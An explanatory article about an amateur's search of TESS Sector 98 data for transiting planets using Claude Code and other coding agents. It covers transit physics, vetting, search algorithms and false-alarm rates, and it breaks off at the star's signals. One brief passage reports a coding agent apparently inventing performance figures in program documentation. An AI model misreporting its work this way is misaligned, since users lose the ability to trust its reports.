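# How Pavlo Rabtsevych used Claude Code to search TESS data for transiting planets

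## Transits, TESS data and coding agents

In September 2026 Pavlo Rabtsevych, a 28-year-old product manager in Spain with no training in astronomy, used Claude Code and other AI tools to search the brightness records of about 126,000 stars. The records came from the Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite (TESS), a NASA space telescope that looks for planets around other stars. He ended up with one fairly strong planet candidate and one weaker one, both at the star TIC 4206066, and neither was a confirmed planet when Wright (2026), in *Did Claude Help an Amateur Astronomer Discover a New Planet?*, reported the search on October 9. (Press reports and his own X account spell the name Pavel Rabtsevich. "TIC" stands for the TESS Input Catalog, whose numbers name the stars that TESS observes.)

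### The depth of a transit

Most planets around other stars are too faint to photograph, so astronomers look for their effect on starlight. If a planet's orbit is almost edge-on as seen from Earth, the planet crosses the face of its star once per orbit and blocks a little of the light. Astronomers call this crossing a transit. On a light curve, a graph of the star's brightness over time, a transit appears as a shallow dip that lasts a few hours and repeats every orbit.

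The size of the dip is a matter of areas. Seen from far away, the star is a bright disc of area π × (star radius)², and the planet in front of it is a dark disc of area π × (planet radius)². The fraction of light that the planet blocks is the second area divided by the first. The π cancels, which leaves

depth = (planet radius / star radius)²

The distance to the star does not affect the fraction of light blocked, since star and planet are effectively equally far from us. Earth's radius is 6,371 km and the Sun's is about 695,700 km. The ratio is 0.00916, and its square is 0.000084, so Earth crossing the Sun would dim it by about 84 parts per million (ppm). Jupiter, eleven times as wide as Earth, would dim it by about 1%.

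Rearranged, the formula gives the planet's radius as the star's radius times the square root of the depth. A light curve therefore gives only the ratio of the two radii, so any error in the star's radius causes the same percentage error in the planet's. Small planets are easier to find around small stars because they block a larger fraction of the light. Tripp (2026), in *A Sub-Earth-Sized TESS Planet Candidate*, reports a dip of 365 ppm in the light of a red dwarf and derives a planet radius of 0.70 times Earth's. The same planet in front of the Sun would produce a dip of about 41 ppm.

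The formula is a simplification. Real stars are brighter in the middle of the disc than at the edge, and a planet that only clips the edge blocks less of the star than one that passes fully in front of it. Light from a second star in the same measurement also makes the dip look shallower, which happens often with TESS.

Few planets transit their stars. The chance that a randomly tilted orbit produces transits is roughly the star's radius divided by the orbit's radius. That is about one in 215 for Earth and the Sun, and about one in nine for a planet that circles a Sun-like star every three days. A transit search therefore has to cover many stars, and most of the planets it finds will orbit close to their stars.

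### How TESS observes

TESS launched on April 18, 2018 and began regular science operations that July, according to NASA. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) leads the mission. The telescope's four cameras together cover a strip of sky 24 by 90 degrees. One camera can view the whole constellation of Orion, according to MIT. Astronomers use "sector" for both the strip and the data from one continuous run of observing it.

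An ordinary sector lasts about 27 days, or two of the spacecraft's orbits around Earth, with a break to send the data down. In Sector 54, in the summer of 2022, the break took 1.19 days and NASA counted 25.05 days of science data. That is long enough to catch about eight transits of a planet that orbits its star every three days, but a planet with a year like Earth's would transit once at most, and usually not at all. Rabtsevych searched Sector 98, which was unusually long. MIT's *Observation Sector 98* dates it from November 9, 2025 to January 5, 2026, and describes it as the second of only two sectors to span four orbits. NASA's *Sector 98* reports 55.94 days of data.

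The cameras take an exposure every two seconds, far more than the spacecraft can send home, so its computer adds the exposures together before transmission. It does so in two ways:

- **Full-frame images** contain every pixel the cameras record. NASA lists one every 30 minutes in the primary mission, one every 10 minutes in the first extension, and one every 200 seconds since then.
- **Postage stamps** are small blocks of pixels around selected stars, which TESS records every two minutes, or every 20 seconds for a few. The core list for the planet search holds 200,000 stars over the whole sky, most of them nearby dwarfs.

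The interval between measurements matters because transits are short. A two-hour transit produces 60 points in a light curve sampled every two minutes, 36 at 200-second intervals and only four at 30-minute intervals. With 60 points, an astronomer may be able to see the planet move onto the star's disc and off it again. The shape of the light curve at those moments helps to distinguish a planet from a pair of stars.

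Software makes a light curve by adding up the brightness in the pixels around a star in each image, then subtracting the drifts shared by many stars on the same detector, which come from the instrument. NASA's Science Processing Operations Center (SPOC) does this for the stars recorded every two minutes. MIT's Quick-Look Pipeline does it for every star in the full-frame images brighter than magnitude 13.5, which is about a thousand times fainter than the naked eye can see. Both sets of light curves go to the Mikulski Archive for Space Telescopes (MAST), where anyone can download them. The mission must deliver each sector's data there within two months of the end of observations.

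TESS has also observed most of the sky repeatedly since 2018. Tripp's red dwarf, for example, appears in eight sectors between 2019 and 2026. Each visit adds more transits to average, and Tripp points out that signals too weak for earlier searches then cross the detection threshold. Tripp's own signal was one of these. SPOC's software had flagged it, but it had not reached the mission's official list of candidates. A weak signal that an outsider finds in public TESS data may therefore have already been detected but not yet followed up. Repeated visits also help test a candidate, because a period measured in one year has to predict the dips in another. Rabtsevych used this test when he looked up his star in data from 2018 and 2020.

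### From signal to confirmed planet

Astronomers do not use the terms for a planet's status consistently. Piccinini, Di Maio and colleagues (2026) note this in *Validation of Ariel candidates orbiting K-M stars* and give their own definitions, which range from a bare signal to a planet with a measured mass.

At the bottom is the signal itself, a repeating dip strong enough for search software to flag. Many such signals are false alarms, which means that noise, the instrument or the star's own flickering produced them. Others are false positives: the dip is real, but no planet orbiting the target star causes it. The main impostors are these:

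- An eclipsing binary is a pair of stars that pass in front of each other, and if they barely overlap, the dip can be as shallow as a planet's.
- A background eclipsing binary lies far behind the target star but falls in the same pixels, so that the target's light dilutes its deep eclipses to planetary size.
- In a hierarchical system the eclipsing pair is bound to the target star, often too close to it for a telescope to separate them.
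- A planet may orbit a neighboring star, in which case the planet is real but the star is wrong, and so is the calculated size.
- Starspots and pulsations make a single star vary in brightness, sometimes at regular intervals.
- Scattered light from the Earth or the Moon enters the cameras at certain points of the spacecraft's orbit; in Sector 98 the Earth's glare reached one camera near the start of every orbit.
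- Momentum dumps, in which the spacecraft resets the spinning wheels that keep it pointed, can leave artifacts in the data, and Sector 98 had eight of them.

False positives that involve a second star are a particular problem for TESS because its pixels are large, each covering about 21 arcseconds of sky. The two stars of GJ 774, the pair that Tripp studied, are 17.6 arcseconds apart, which is less than the width of a pixel. A signal that amounts to a 365 ppm dip in the brighter star's light would have to be a 1,089 ppm dip if it came from the fainter star.

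A signal becomes a candidate when it passes vetting, a series of checks meant to expose false alarms and false positives. The mission keeps an official list of candidates. According to MIT, software filters the flagged signals, a team reviews those that remain, and each signal the team judges a likely planet receives a number as a TESS Object of Interest. Outsiders can submit their own candidates through ExoFOP, a website where astronomers share follow-up observations. MIT relabels an object if later observations show it to be a false positive or a false alarm.

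Validation is a calculation. A program such as TRICERATOPS takes the light curve, the star's properties and the positions of its neighbors, and works out how probable each of a fixed set of explanations is. Three of them have a planet transiting the target star: with no unseen companion, with an unseen companion star bound to it, or with an unrelated star in the same line of sight. The false positive probability (FPP) is whatever those three leave over:

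FPP = 1 − (P₁ + P₂ + P₃)

A separate figure, the nearby false positive probability, is the chance that the signal comes from a neighboring star that telescopes can see separately. Piccinini and colleagues call a planet validated if the FPP is below 1.5% and the nearby figure is below 0.1%. These limits are conventions, and *TESS Hunt for Young and Maturing Exoplanets (THYME) XI* (2024) gives 1% as the usual limit for the FPP. The planet in *TOI-2407 b* (2025) has an FPP of 0.5%, which is below both FPP limits. Tripp's candidate has an FPP of 26%, mostly because the planet might orbit the other star, and Tripp says it is not validated.

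A low FPP is weaker evidence for a planet if nobody has first ruled out a false alarm, because TRICERATOPS does not consider instrumental faults or stellar variability. The program can also classify real planets as false positives. Piccinini and colleagues validated 56 of 318 candidates, but the 29 signals they classed as false positives include at least seven that other teams have since confirmed as planets. They present their results as a priority list for observers and do not claim to have settled what each signal is.

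Astronomers normally need a planet's mass to count it as confirmed. They usually measure it by radial velocity, using a spectrograph to detect tiny shifts in the color of the star's light as the planet's gravity pulls the star back and forth. Mass matters because a transit gives only size, and giant planets, brown dwarfs (objects between planets and stars in mass) and the smallest stars can all be about equally wide. Sometimes an upper limit on the mass is enough to rule out a star. *HD 21520 b* (2024) combines a statistical validation with velocity measurements that limit the object's mass to at most 16.8 times Earth's, which is far too little for a star or a brown dwarf.

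NASA's public catalog of planets uses the word "confirmed" more loosely. It has no separate status for validated planets and lists every planet it accepts as confirmed, as NASA Exoplanet Archive's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. A planet needs a peer-reviewed paper and enough follow-up to make a false positive unlikely, according to NASA Exoplanet Archive's *Exoplanet Criteria for Inclusion in the Archive*. By that standard, the number of confirmed TESS planets reached 1,000 in October 2026, out of 6,445 planets from all sources, as IPAC's *(More Than) One Thousand TESS Planets!* announced. A month earlier, the NASA Exoplanet Archive showed 936 confirmed TESS planets and 8,148 entries in its table of TESS candidates. Some of the other entries are no longer considered possible planets, because the mission's list also keeps known false positives, according to STScI, the institute that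 runs MAST.

News reports often skip these steps. Carballeda (2026) writes in the headline of *Depuis son bureau avec l'aide de l'IA, ce chercheur indépendant* that Rabtsevych discovered a new planet. Wright is careful about Rabtsevych's candidates but writes that a NASA model has identified around 7,000 exoplanets in TESS data, whereas Astrobiology reports 7,000 candidates.

### What a coding agent does

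A coding agent is a language model that can act on a computer as well as answer in text. It writes a program, runs it, reads the output and uses it to choose the next step. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, is a coding agent that runs from a command line and takes instructions in ordinary English. If a user asks it to search a folder of light curves for stars that dim at regular intervals, it might open one file to see how the data are laid out, write a short program to load it, and fix the program if it fails. Once the program works for one star, the agent can run it on all of them, sort the results and plot the best ones for the user to look at.

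The model writes an ordinary program to process the light curves and interprets the program's summary, rather than reading the light curves directly. At one measurement every 200 seconds, a run as long as Sector 98 gives about 24,000 points per star, so 126,000 stars would give three billion. An error in the program can therefore affect every star without producing an error message.

Ballyhoura Observatory's *My ideas on Generative AI use in Astronomy* describes a smaller job almost prompt by prompt. In October 2025 its author, an amateur astronomer, asked Claude Code for a program that would measure a star's brightness across a few hundred telescope images. The first version worked at a basic level. Over the next nine days and about 50 prompts, the author pasted in error messages, asked for better comparison stars and had the agent speed up the code, until the program produced a clean transit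 dip for the known planet TrES-3 b. The author's usual software took 12 to 15 hours to process such a set of images. The author also had to ask where the performance figures in the program's documentation had come from, and told the agent to delete them if it had made them up.

Light-curve work suits coding agents because the data are free and come in standard formats, and a new program can be tested on known planets. Most of the software is also free, so an agent can assemble a search largely from parts that astronomers wrote and tested. Astropy, the library behind the Ballyhoura program, handles astronomical files and calculations, and NASA points newcomers to Lightkurve for TESS data. *ExoVetter and a TESS Exoplanet Transit Search of Kepler Stars* (Cowing, 2026) introduces exoVetter, a Python package for vetting. Anyone can also download TRICERATOPS or NASA's candidate-sorting model, ExoMiner++,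 from GitHub.

Kevin Hardegree-Ullman, a research scientist at the NASA Exoplanet Science Institute, told Wright that he expects people to keep using AI tools this way, to "string together publicly available code" for searches and basic vetting. He is more doubtful that the tools will help confirm planets, which is limited by a shortage of telescope time. Someone also has to check the agent's work. The Ballyhoura author, a professional software engineer with about eight years' experience of measuring stars, could tell when a plot looked wrong. Rabtsevych had no such training in astronomy and told Wright that he checked the models' answers against other models.

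## What Rabtsevych says he did

Rabtsevych announced his candidate in a thread on X on October 7, 2026. That week he also uploaded the times when the star should dim if the planet exists to Zenodo, a public repository for research files. Wright's interview with him appeared two days after the thread and describes his method in more detail than later reports. Among those later reports, PCWPlus' *A Claude Code segítségével felfedezhettek egy új bolygót* relies on a Cybernews story, and Darth Sahara's *Claude Code помог найти возможную экзопланету в архиве NASA* (2026) relies on one by XDA. All three accounts depend on what Rabtsevych has said about his own work. Kevin Hardegree-Ullman, the astronomer in Wright's article, discusses planet searches in general and gives no opinion on this star.

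Rabtsevych opened the thread with "I think I found a planet nobody knew existed" and added that it had gone unnoticed in NASA data for seven years. In another post, he wrote that the finding would get "a lot more serious" if the star dimmed on time in November, and promised to report the result if it did not. He also told Wright that something other than a planet might be causing the pattern.

He has no telescope. For this project he needed an internet connection and subscriptions to several AI tools. He was used to handling data, though. He told Wright that only a couple of years ago his job had meant building many spreadsheets and working through data sets. It is unclear whether he can program. Someone who cannot read an agent's code has to judge it by its results, and a wrong result in astronomy may look reasonable to a newcomer.

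### The data he chose

Wright links to MIT's page for Sector 98, and the dates in the article match that sector's. The figure of 126,000 stars comes from Rabtsevych. He does not explain in the interview why he picked this sector, but its length made it a good choice. A planet with an orbit of 3.18 days, the period he eventually found, would transit 17 or 18 times in the sector's 56 days of data, compared with about eight times in the roughly 25 days of data from an ordinary sector. His weaker candidate, which has a period of 11.13 days, would transit about five times instead of two or three.

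Wright does not name the set of light curves, but most of them probably came from TESS's full-frame images, because there were too many stars for the mission's two-minute observations. TESS's cameras cover about 5% of the sky at a time, so a typical sector should contain roughly 10,000 of the 200,000 stars on the core list for those observations. Astronomers can ask for other stars to be added, but those requests add far too few to reach 126,000. The full-frame images show far more than 126,000 stars, so either Rabtsevych or the people who prepared the light curves must have selected some of them before the search began.

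The mission's two-month deadline required the Sector 98 data to be in the public archive by early March 2026. Other planet hunters and the mission's own software therefore had about half a year to search the same observations before he started.

### From 126,000 stars to one

According to Wright, Rabtsevych gave the data to three AI systems: Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Jev, from a company called TypeSafe. He told them to look for patterns of dimming that could indicate planets, and narrowed the list of candidates over repeated rounds. If the agents worked in the usual way, they wrote a program that tested each star for regular dips in brightness, ran it and showed him the results.

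He did not accept the first results. "I pushed them, round after round, to improve their own methods," he told Wright. He does not say in the interview how many rounds there were or how many stars survived each one. The search and the later tests took about two weeks in total.

That schedule left little time for inspecting light curves by eye. At ten seconds each, the light curves of 126,000 stars would take 350 hours, or almost nine 40-hour weeks. Rabtsevych could have looked at only a small share of them, so the software largely determined which stars he saw, and he would probably never have known about a real planet that it ranked too low.

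Each time a searcher changes the method and reruns it on the same data, the risk of mistaking noise for a planet grows, and it is tempting to stop as soon as a good candidate turns up. The best protection is to check the candidate against data not used in the search.

According to Wright, Rabtsevych chose TIC 4206066 from the recent data, then looked up the star's measurements from 2020 and 2018 and found dips at the same interval in both. If he worked in that order, the older data could not have influenced his choice of star, which makes the match more persuasive.

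The second-hand reports from PCWPlus and Darth Sahara say instead that Rabtsevych noticed a star that dimmed for about two hours every three days and then used AI tools to check his idea. That would make the AI's part much smaller, since the tools would only have tested a star he had already found. Wright's version is more reliable because it comes from an interview, and it matches Rabtsevych's own description of a search he planned, which went through 126,000 stars and was followed by dozens of tests on one of them.

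Put in order, the account looks like this:

| Step | When | AI tools that Wright names |
|---|---|---|
| Search of the Sector 98 data | September 2026 | Claude Code, Codex and Jev |
| Comparison with data from 2018 and 2020 | After he had picked out the star | None specifically |
| 74 tests of the planet explanation | After the search | Claude Code |
| Report to MIT, with a request to observe the star again | By October 9 | None |
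| Upload of predicted transit times to Zenodo | Week of October 5 | None |

MIT approved the request, according to Wright, and scheduled the observations for October 31 to November 26.

### Who did what

Rabtsevych says that he planned the search, decided which tests to run, judged whether each result was strong enough and chose what to keep. He is less explicit about the agents' role, but he calls the methods "their own" and says he could not have processed so much data without the agents. Most likely, they designed and ran most of the analysis while he set the goals, asked for improvements and made the decisions.

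It is harder to tell how independently Rabtsevych made those decisions. Choosing good tests requires knowing what can imitate a planet, and he had no training in that. A language model can easily list the standard checks, so he may have chosen from tests the agents proposed. He may equally have read up on the subject and drawn up the list himself. Either would fit his statement that he decided which tests to run, but in the first case the models would have supplied much of the astronomical judgment as well as the code.

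His main safeguard was to compare the models' answers with one another. Wright does not report how he did this, which affects how much it helps. If a second model received only the raw data and wrote its own program, agreement between the two would be good evidence against a simple coding error, such as a mistake in the time stamps. If it only commented on the first model's result, it could easily have accepted the same error. Even two separate programs can miss the same problem, for example if both models leave out the same check.

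The headlines give Claude more credit than the evidence supports. Wright, PCWPlus and Darth Sahara name only Claude or Claude Code in their headlines and mention the other two tools, Codex and Jev, further down. PCWPlus suggests that the planet will count as another discovery for Claude if the new observations support the theory.

Claude Code's role is the best documented, because all three reports say that Rabtsevych used it for the 74 tests. None of them says which tool or tools first picked out TIC 4206066, or what Codex and Jev each contributed.

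The Claude model is also unidentified. Claude Code can run on different Claude models, which vary in ability, so the search is weak evidence of what any particular model can do. It better shows what one persistent person could do in two weeks with several AI tools.

### What is public

The TESS archive is open, so anyone can look for the dips at TIC 4206066 without relying on Rabtsevych's software. His thread and predicted transit times are also public, and Wright reproduces two of his screenshots.

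The press reports do not include his prompts, code or logs, the full list of tests or the report he sent to MIT. Readers of the coverage can therefore check whether the star dims, but cannot retrace his search. The missing details matter most for the candidates he rejected, because noise alone will produce some convincing signals if the list of candidates is long enough. One good signal is more impressive if the search produced three promising stars than if it produced three hundred.

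The period reported in the press, 3.18 days, is also too imprecise to connect the old dips with the new ones. Because it is rounded to two decimal places, it could be off by as much as seven minutes per orbit. The planet, if it exists, would have completed about 800 orbits between late 2018 and late 2025, so the error could grow to four days, which is longer than the orbit itself. Connecting the dips requires starting with a more precise period or working one out from the data.

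Tripp, who also works outside any institution, gives a fuller record in a paper on GJ 774. The paper reports a period of 4.225138 days, with an uncertainty of about one second. It separates the data used to choose the signal from the 2026 data, which Tripp kept for a later check, so readers can see which results are independent of the search.

Tripp also lists the sources searched for earlier claims of a planet or candidate at either star: ExoFOP, the NASA Exoplanet Archive, the exoplanet.eu catalog, the lists from the automated systems ExoMiner++ and RAVEN, and the publications indexed in the astronomical database SIMBAD. Rabtsevych's statement that nobody knew about his planet needs the same kind of support. Wright treats the planet as previously unidentified but does not describe a search of these sources.

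## How a program finds repeating dips among 126,000 stars

A planet 1.4 times as wide as Earth dims a star slightly smaller than the Sun by about 200 ppm. The scatter from one measurement to the next is often larger than that, so a single transit can be invisible in the light curve. A search program has to combine many transits to detect the dip, without knowing when they happen or how far apart they are. The standard method has five steps: remove bad measurements, flatten slow changes in brightness, fold the light curve at thousands of trial periods, fit a box-shaped dip at each period, and rank the results.

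Rabtsevych's agents may have worked this way, but Wright does not name an algorithm, a detection threshold or any test of what the search could have missed. The details below describe standard practice, and the agents may have skipped or changed any of them.

### Cleaning and flattening the light curve

The program first deletes unreliable measurements. In the search that Dallas, Mullally and colleagues (2026) ran to demonstrate exoVetter, the program dropped every point that the light-curve software had marked as poor. It also dropped the stretches of time that the mission's release notes list as bad for a whole sector because of scattered light or temperature changes.

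Many programs then delete outliers, and the rule they use can change the result. Tripp removed only points far above the star's normal brightness, because points far below it might belong to a transit. One search algorithm then ranked the signal at GJ 774 third, behind glitches in single measurements. When Tripp also removed low points, the same algorithm ranked the signal first by a wide margin. Tripp reports both results and discloses choosing the second rule after looking at the data. A coding agent told to improve its method could easily make the same kind of change.

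The cleaned light curve still drifts because dark spots move in and out of view as the star rotates, and because some of the spacecraft's drift remains after the mission's corrections. To flatten the curve, the program divides each measurement by the typical brightness in a window around it. A two-hour dip fills only a ninth of an 18-hour window, the length Tripp used, so it hardly affects the typical value. The same dip would fill most of a three-hour window, and flattening would erase much of the planet's signal along with the drift.

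*Wotan* (2019) compares flattening methods by adding simulated transits to real light curves and then searching for them. The best window was about three times as long as the transit, or six hours for a two-hour dip. Tukey's biweight filter was the best choice in many cases. It computes a local average that gives little weight to points far from the rest, so a deep transit barely changes it. The filter preserves a 200 ppm dip less well because the dip's points do not stand out from the scatter. A two-hour dip of 200 ppm would lower an ordinary six-hour average by a third of that depth, leaving only about 133 ppm after flattening.

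A longer window preserves more of the dip but also more of the star's own variation, so astronomers choose different lengths. Lafarga, Armstrong and colleagues used a four-day window to flatten the light curves of 2.26 million stars in *Automatic search for transiting planets in TESS-SPOC FFIs with RAVEN* (2026). In *Finding Circumbinary Planets* (2026), a search for planets that orbit pairs of stars, the program flattened each light curve 21 times, with windows from one to three days long. A dip had to appear in at least 18 of the 21 versions to count as independent of the flattening. This is a useful check on software that an agent has written, because flattening can create false dips as well as remove real ones.

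### Folding the curve and fitting a box

To fold a light curve, the program cuts it into pieces one trial period long and lays them on top of one another. The transits line up only if the trial period is quite accurate. A planet with a 3.18-day orbit would transit about 17 times in Sector 98. If the trial period were ten minutes too long, the last transit would land 160 minutes away from the first, which is longer than a two-hour dip.

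Longer data sets need a finer grid of periods because an error in the trial period adds up over more orbits. In *A box-fitting algorithm in the search for periodic transits*, Kovács, Zucker and Mazeh (2002) usually tried 4,000 frequencies on 60 days of simulated data, about the length of Sector 98. Tripp tried 260,000 periods on data spread over seven years.

The algorithm that Kovács and colleagues describe, box-fitting least squares (BLS), became a standard tool for transit searches. It assumes that the star has only two levels of brightness, normal and slightly dimmed. After subtracting the mean brightness, the program does the following at each trial period:

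1. Convert the time of each measurement to a phase, which is its position within the period, and sort the measurements by phase.
2. Group them into bins to save computing time.
3. Place a box over a run of neighboring bins. Add up the weights of the points inside to get r, and add up weight × brightness to get s. The weights of all the points sum to one, and noisier points have smaller weights. If all points are equally noisy, r is simply the fraction of them inside the box.
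4. Calculate the two brightness levels that fit best. These are the averages, s/r inside the box and −s/(1 − r) outside it.
5. Score the fit: SR = √( s² / [r(1 − r)] ).
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every starting point and every plausible width, and keep the highest score.

The box with the highest score has the smallest squared differences from the data, hence "least squares" in the method's name. The depth of the dip is the difference between the two levels, so the score also equals depth × √[r(1 − r)]. A two-hour dip every 3.18 days takes up 2.6% of the orbit, and at 200 ppm it scores about 32 ppm. Because the formula squares s, a brief brightening scores as well as a dip of the same size, so the program has to check which it has found.

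The number of bins matters too. With 50 bins, each would cover 92 minutes of a 3.18-day orbit, and a two-hour dip would share its bins with a lot of normal starlight. With 200 bins, each covers 23 minutes. Kovács and colleagues found that going from 50 bins to 200 often made signals much easier to detect, though it took more computing.

Once the program has tried every period, it has a list of scores in which a planet should stand out as a narrow peak. Kovács and colleagues measure how far the peak stands out with the signal detection efficiency (SDE):

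SDE = (highest score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

A planet also produces peaks at simple multiples and fractions of its period, so one with a period of 3.18 days may also show up at 1.59 and 6.36 days. Lafarga and colleagues keep the five highest peaks for each star and skip any at half or double the period of a stronger one. The exoVetter search instead deletes the points inside the strongest dip and runs again, which can reveal a second planet orbiting the same star.

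None of this needs a large computer. The exoVetter search covered 324,530 light curves in under 20 minutes on 480 rented machines, for less than $7, and Dallas and colleagues say a typical laptop would take about a week. Those light curves had one point every 30 minutes. Sector 98's full-frame images come nine times as often and cover twice as long a period, so searching them would take more computation per star unless the program first averaged neighboring points. Two weeks is still a plausible time to search 126,000 stars.

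### Transit least squares

A real transit has sloping sides and a rounded floor. Michael Hippke and René Heller replaced the box with a curve of this shape in *Transit Least Squares* (2019). Their algorithm, TLS, tries many periods, transit times and durations, much as BLS does. It picks the combination with the smallest χ², the sum of the squared differences between data and curve, each divided by the square of the expected noise.

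The better fit helps most with small planets. In *Transit least-squares survey*, Heller, Rodenbeck and Hippke (2019) applied TLS to K2-32, a star with three known planets about the size of Neptune. The program found all three, and then an Earth-sized fourth with a period of 4.35 days that earlier searches had missed. The fourth planet's signal had an SDE of 26.1, far above the usual cutoffs.

TLS does not always do better than BLS. TLS ranked Tripp's signal third, behind the glitches, while BLS ranked it first in data cleaned by the same rule. Running both takes little computing time, and if only one finds a signal, the individual transits are worth checking. Both assume that transits are evenly spaced. If the pull of another planet makes them early or late, TLS usually still finds them as long as the shifts are shorter than the transit, according to *Transit least-squares survey IV. Earth-like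 transiting planets expected from the PLATO mission* (2022).

### How strong a dip has to be

Averaging reduces random noise. If each measurement has a scatter σ and the errors are independent, the average of N measurements has a scatter of σ/√N. The signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) of a repeating dip is its depth divided by that smaller scatter:

S/N = (depth / σ) × √(number of points in transit)

At one measurement every 200 seconds, a two-hour transit contains 36 points. If the dip is 200 ppm deep and the scatter is 500 ppm per measurement, a single transit has an S/N of (200/500) × √36 = 2.4, which is too weak to notice. Seventeen transits in Sector 98 contain 612 points and give an S/N of 0.4 × √612 = 9.9. An ordinary sector would contain only eight transits, with 288 points and an S/N of 6.8. If the planet took 11 days to orbit, Sector 98 would contain five transits and the S/N would be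 5.4.

S/N grows with the square root of the number of transits, so a dip half as deep needs four times as many transits to reach the same S/N, as does a dip of the same depth in a star with twice the scatter.

Not all programs define S/N this way. The exoVetter search divides the depth by the scatter of single points and leaves out the square root. On that scale the dip in the example scores 0.4 however many transits there are, and the program stops searching once a signal scores below 1, so a search for shallow planets with those settings would miss it. NASA's pipeline uses a cutoff of 7.1 for its multiple event statistic, while Lafarga and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.8 for a measure with the same name. If an agent reports an S/N of 7, the user needs to know which formula it used.

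### False alarms in a large search

Kovács and colleagues recommend an S/N above 6 for a significant detection. Below about 5, their simulated results were mostly noise. But they tested one light curve at a time, and in a search of 126,000 stars, noise is far more likely to resemble a planet at least once.

Every combination of period, starting point and width is one trial. Neighboring trials use almost the same measurements, so the number of independent trials is much smaller than the number the program runs. If each star has 10,000 independent trials, which is an assumed round figure, the whole search has 126,000 × 10,000 = 1.26 billion. For Gaussian noise, the familiar bell curve, the expected number of false alarms is that total times the chance that one trial exceeds the threshold:

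| S/N threshold | Chance per trial | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 360 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 1.2 |
| 7.1 | 1 in 1.6 trillion | 0.0008 |

Raising the threshold from 6 to 7.1 cuts the false alarms by a factor of about 1,600. It also leaves a margin in case the assumed number of trials is too low. With ten times as many trials, a threshold of 6 would let through about 12 false alarms, and 7.1 almost none. However, the higher threshold also rejects some real planets, and would reject the one in the example if TESS had watched it for only an ordinary sector.

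The same problem affects searches that rank stars by SDE. Kovács and colleagues ran BLS on simulated light curves that contained only noise and fitted a formula to the highest peaks. With 4,000 trial frequencies, the formula gives a chance of about 1% that noise alone produces an SDE above 6. Across 126,000 stars, that means nearly 1,500 false alarms. For TLS, requiring an SDE of at least 9 keeps the false-alarm rate in simulated noise below one in 10,000, which could still leave about a dozen. *Transit least-squares survey IV* also requires an S/N above 7.

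### Why real noise is worse

These calculations assume that the measurements' errors are independent of one another. In real TESS data, errors a few minutes apart tend to be similar, because scattered light, the star's flickering and small changes in the telescope's pointing can last for hours. Astronomers call this red noise. Averaging the points within one transit does little to reduce it, because similar errors don't cancel out.

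Even a small amount of red noise lowers the S/N considerably in this example. Random scatter alone leaves an uncertainty of 500/√36 = 83 ppm in the depth of each transit. If red noise adds another 100 ppm that varies from transit to transit, the total uncertainty per transit is √(83² + 100²) = 130 ppm, and the S/N of the 17 transits drops from 9.9 to 6.3.

The effect on false alarms is larger. A program that ignores the red noise still divides by 83 ppm, so a signal it reports at 7.1 is really at about 4.5. By the calculation above, 1.26 billion trials would then produce about 3,500 false alarms instead of practically none.

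Astronomers can test how strong a false signal the noise at a particular star can produce by scrambling the star's light curve and searching it again. Tripp removed the transits at GJ 774 A, shifted the data within each sector and reversed some sectors in time. This preserves most of the red noise but prevents any periodic signal from lining up across the sectors. In 100 scrambled light curves and 40 upside-down ones, the strongest false peak had an S/N of 11.85. The real signal passed the test, with an S/N of 13.4 in the same search. A signal with an S/N of 9.9 would have been much less convincing at this star, even though its Gaussian false-alarm probability would be tiny.

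Even when none of 100 scrambled light curves matches the real signal, the false-alarm probability for that star could be as high as 3%. At that rate, a search of 126,000 stars would produce nearly 3,800 false alarms. A search that large needs either far more scrambled runs or new data in which to look for the same signal.

Spurious signals are common in large searches. Lafarga and colleagues found at least one peak above their initial cutoffs for 80% of their stars. An unusually large number of peaks had periods near 14 days, about half the length of a TESS sector, and the researchers attribute most of these to the instrument. They then used machine-learning models to pick out the signals that looked like transits, which cut the list from 5.66 million signals to 14,815.

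The exoVetter search gives a more direct measure of false alarms because NASA's Kepler telescope had already observed the same stars with much less noise. If TESS data show a dip at a star where Kepler found nothing, the dip is probably false. BLS produced 380,497 detections among 311,381 light curves of such stars. A cut on signal strength and a series of automated checks reduced them to 159. At that rate, about 64 false alarms would remain from 126,000 light curves after the checks. This is only a rough guide to Rabtsevych's search, which used a longer sector and probably different stars, but it suggests that automated checks alone would have left false alarms on his list.

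### What a search misses

A stricter threshold always reduces false alarms, so a search can have a low false-alarm rate and still miss many planets. To measure how many it misses, astronomers add artificial transits to real light curves and run the whole search on them. They vary the depth and period and record which transits the program finds. They have to add the transits before flattening the light curves, or the test will not show how much of the signal flattening removes.

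The tester also has to decide what counts as a recovery. Lafarga and colleagues require the program to find the period to within 2% and the time of a transit to within half a day. They set their initial cutoffs at the level below which recovery became noticeably worse.

Artificial transits can also help assess a single candidate. When Tripp injected copies of the GJ 774 signal at nearby periods, 136 of 147 scored higher than every false peak from the scrambled and inverted data. The real signal scored higher than 87% of the copies. Tripp takes this as a sign that the measured depth is probably too large, since a weak signal is most likely to cross a threshold when noise deepens it. The same bias can make any planet found near the limit of a search look slightly bigger than it is.

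Another test is whether the automated checks keep signals that are real, such as those of known planets. In the exoVetter search, the checks kept 75% of the detections that matched signals Kepler had seen, and 89% of the strong ones with periods up to 12 days. Some of those signals come from eclipsing binaries, so the percentages measure how well the checks keep real dips, whether or not a planet causes them.

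Tests designed by the person running the search can be too easy. Pagés Navarrete (2026), in *A CNN search for ultra-short-period planets in TESS*, trained a neural network to recognize planets in folded light curves. In tests that paired a planet with a false positive, the network scored the planet higher in 97% of pairs when the false positives came from a catalog of eclipsing binaries. With false positives that had passed earlier TESS vetting, the figure fell to 50%, no better than chance. An earlier version had done even better on simulated data but found fewer than a quarter of the real planets, because it had learned to treat narrow, pointed dips as binaries, a pattern that held only in the simulations. Three successive versions also rejected TOI-141 b, a confirmed planet with a dip of about 250 ppm, probably because the training data contained few planets like it.

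An agent that writes both a search program and its test could make the same mistake, for example by injecting only deep transits into quiet stars. Rabtsevych could have guarded against this by checking whether his search found the known planets in Sector 98, but the press reports do not mention such a check or an injection test. This omission does not weaken the signal at TIC 4206066, but readers cannot tell from the published account for how many of the 126,000 stars his search could have detected a planet that small.

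## The two signals at TIC 4206066

TIC 4206066 is roughly 116 light-years from Earth and a little smaller than the Sun, according to Wright. The press reports do not give its radius, mass or temperature. They do give some figures for the two signals. The length of the dips comes from PCWPlus and Darth Sahara, and the rest from Wright:

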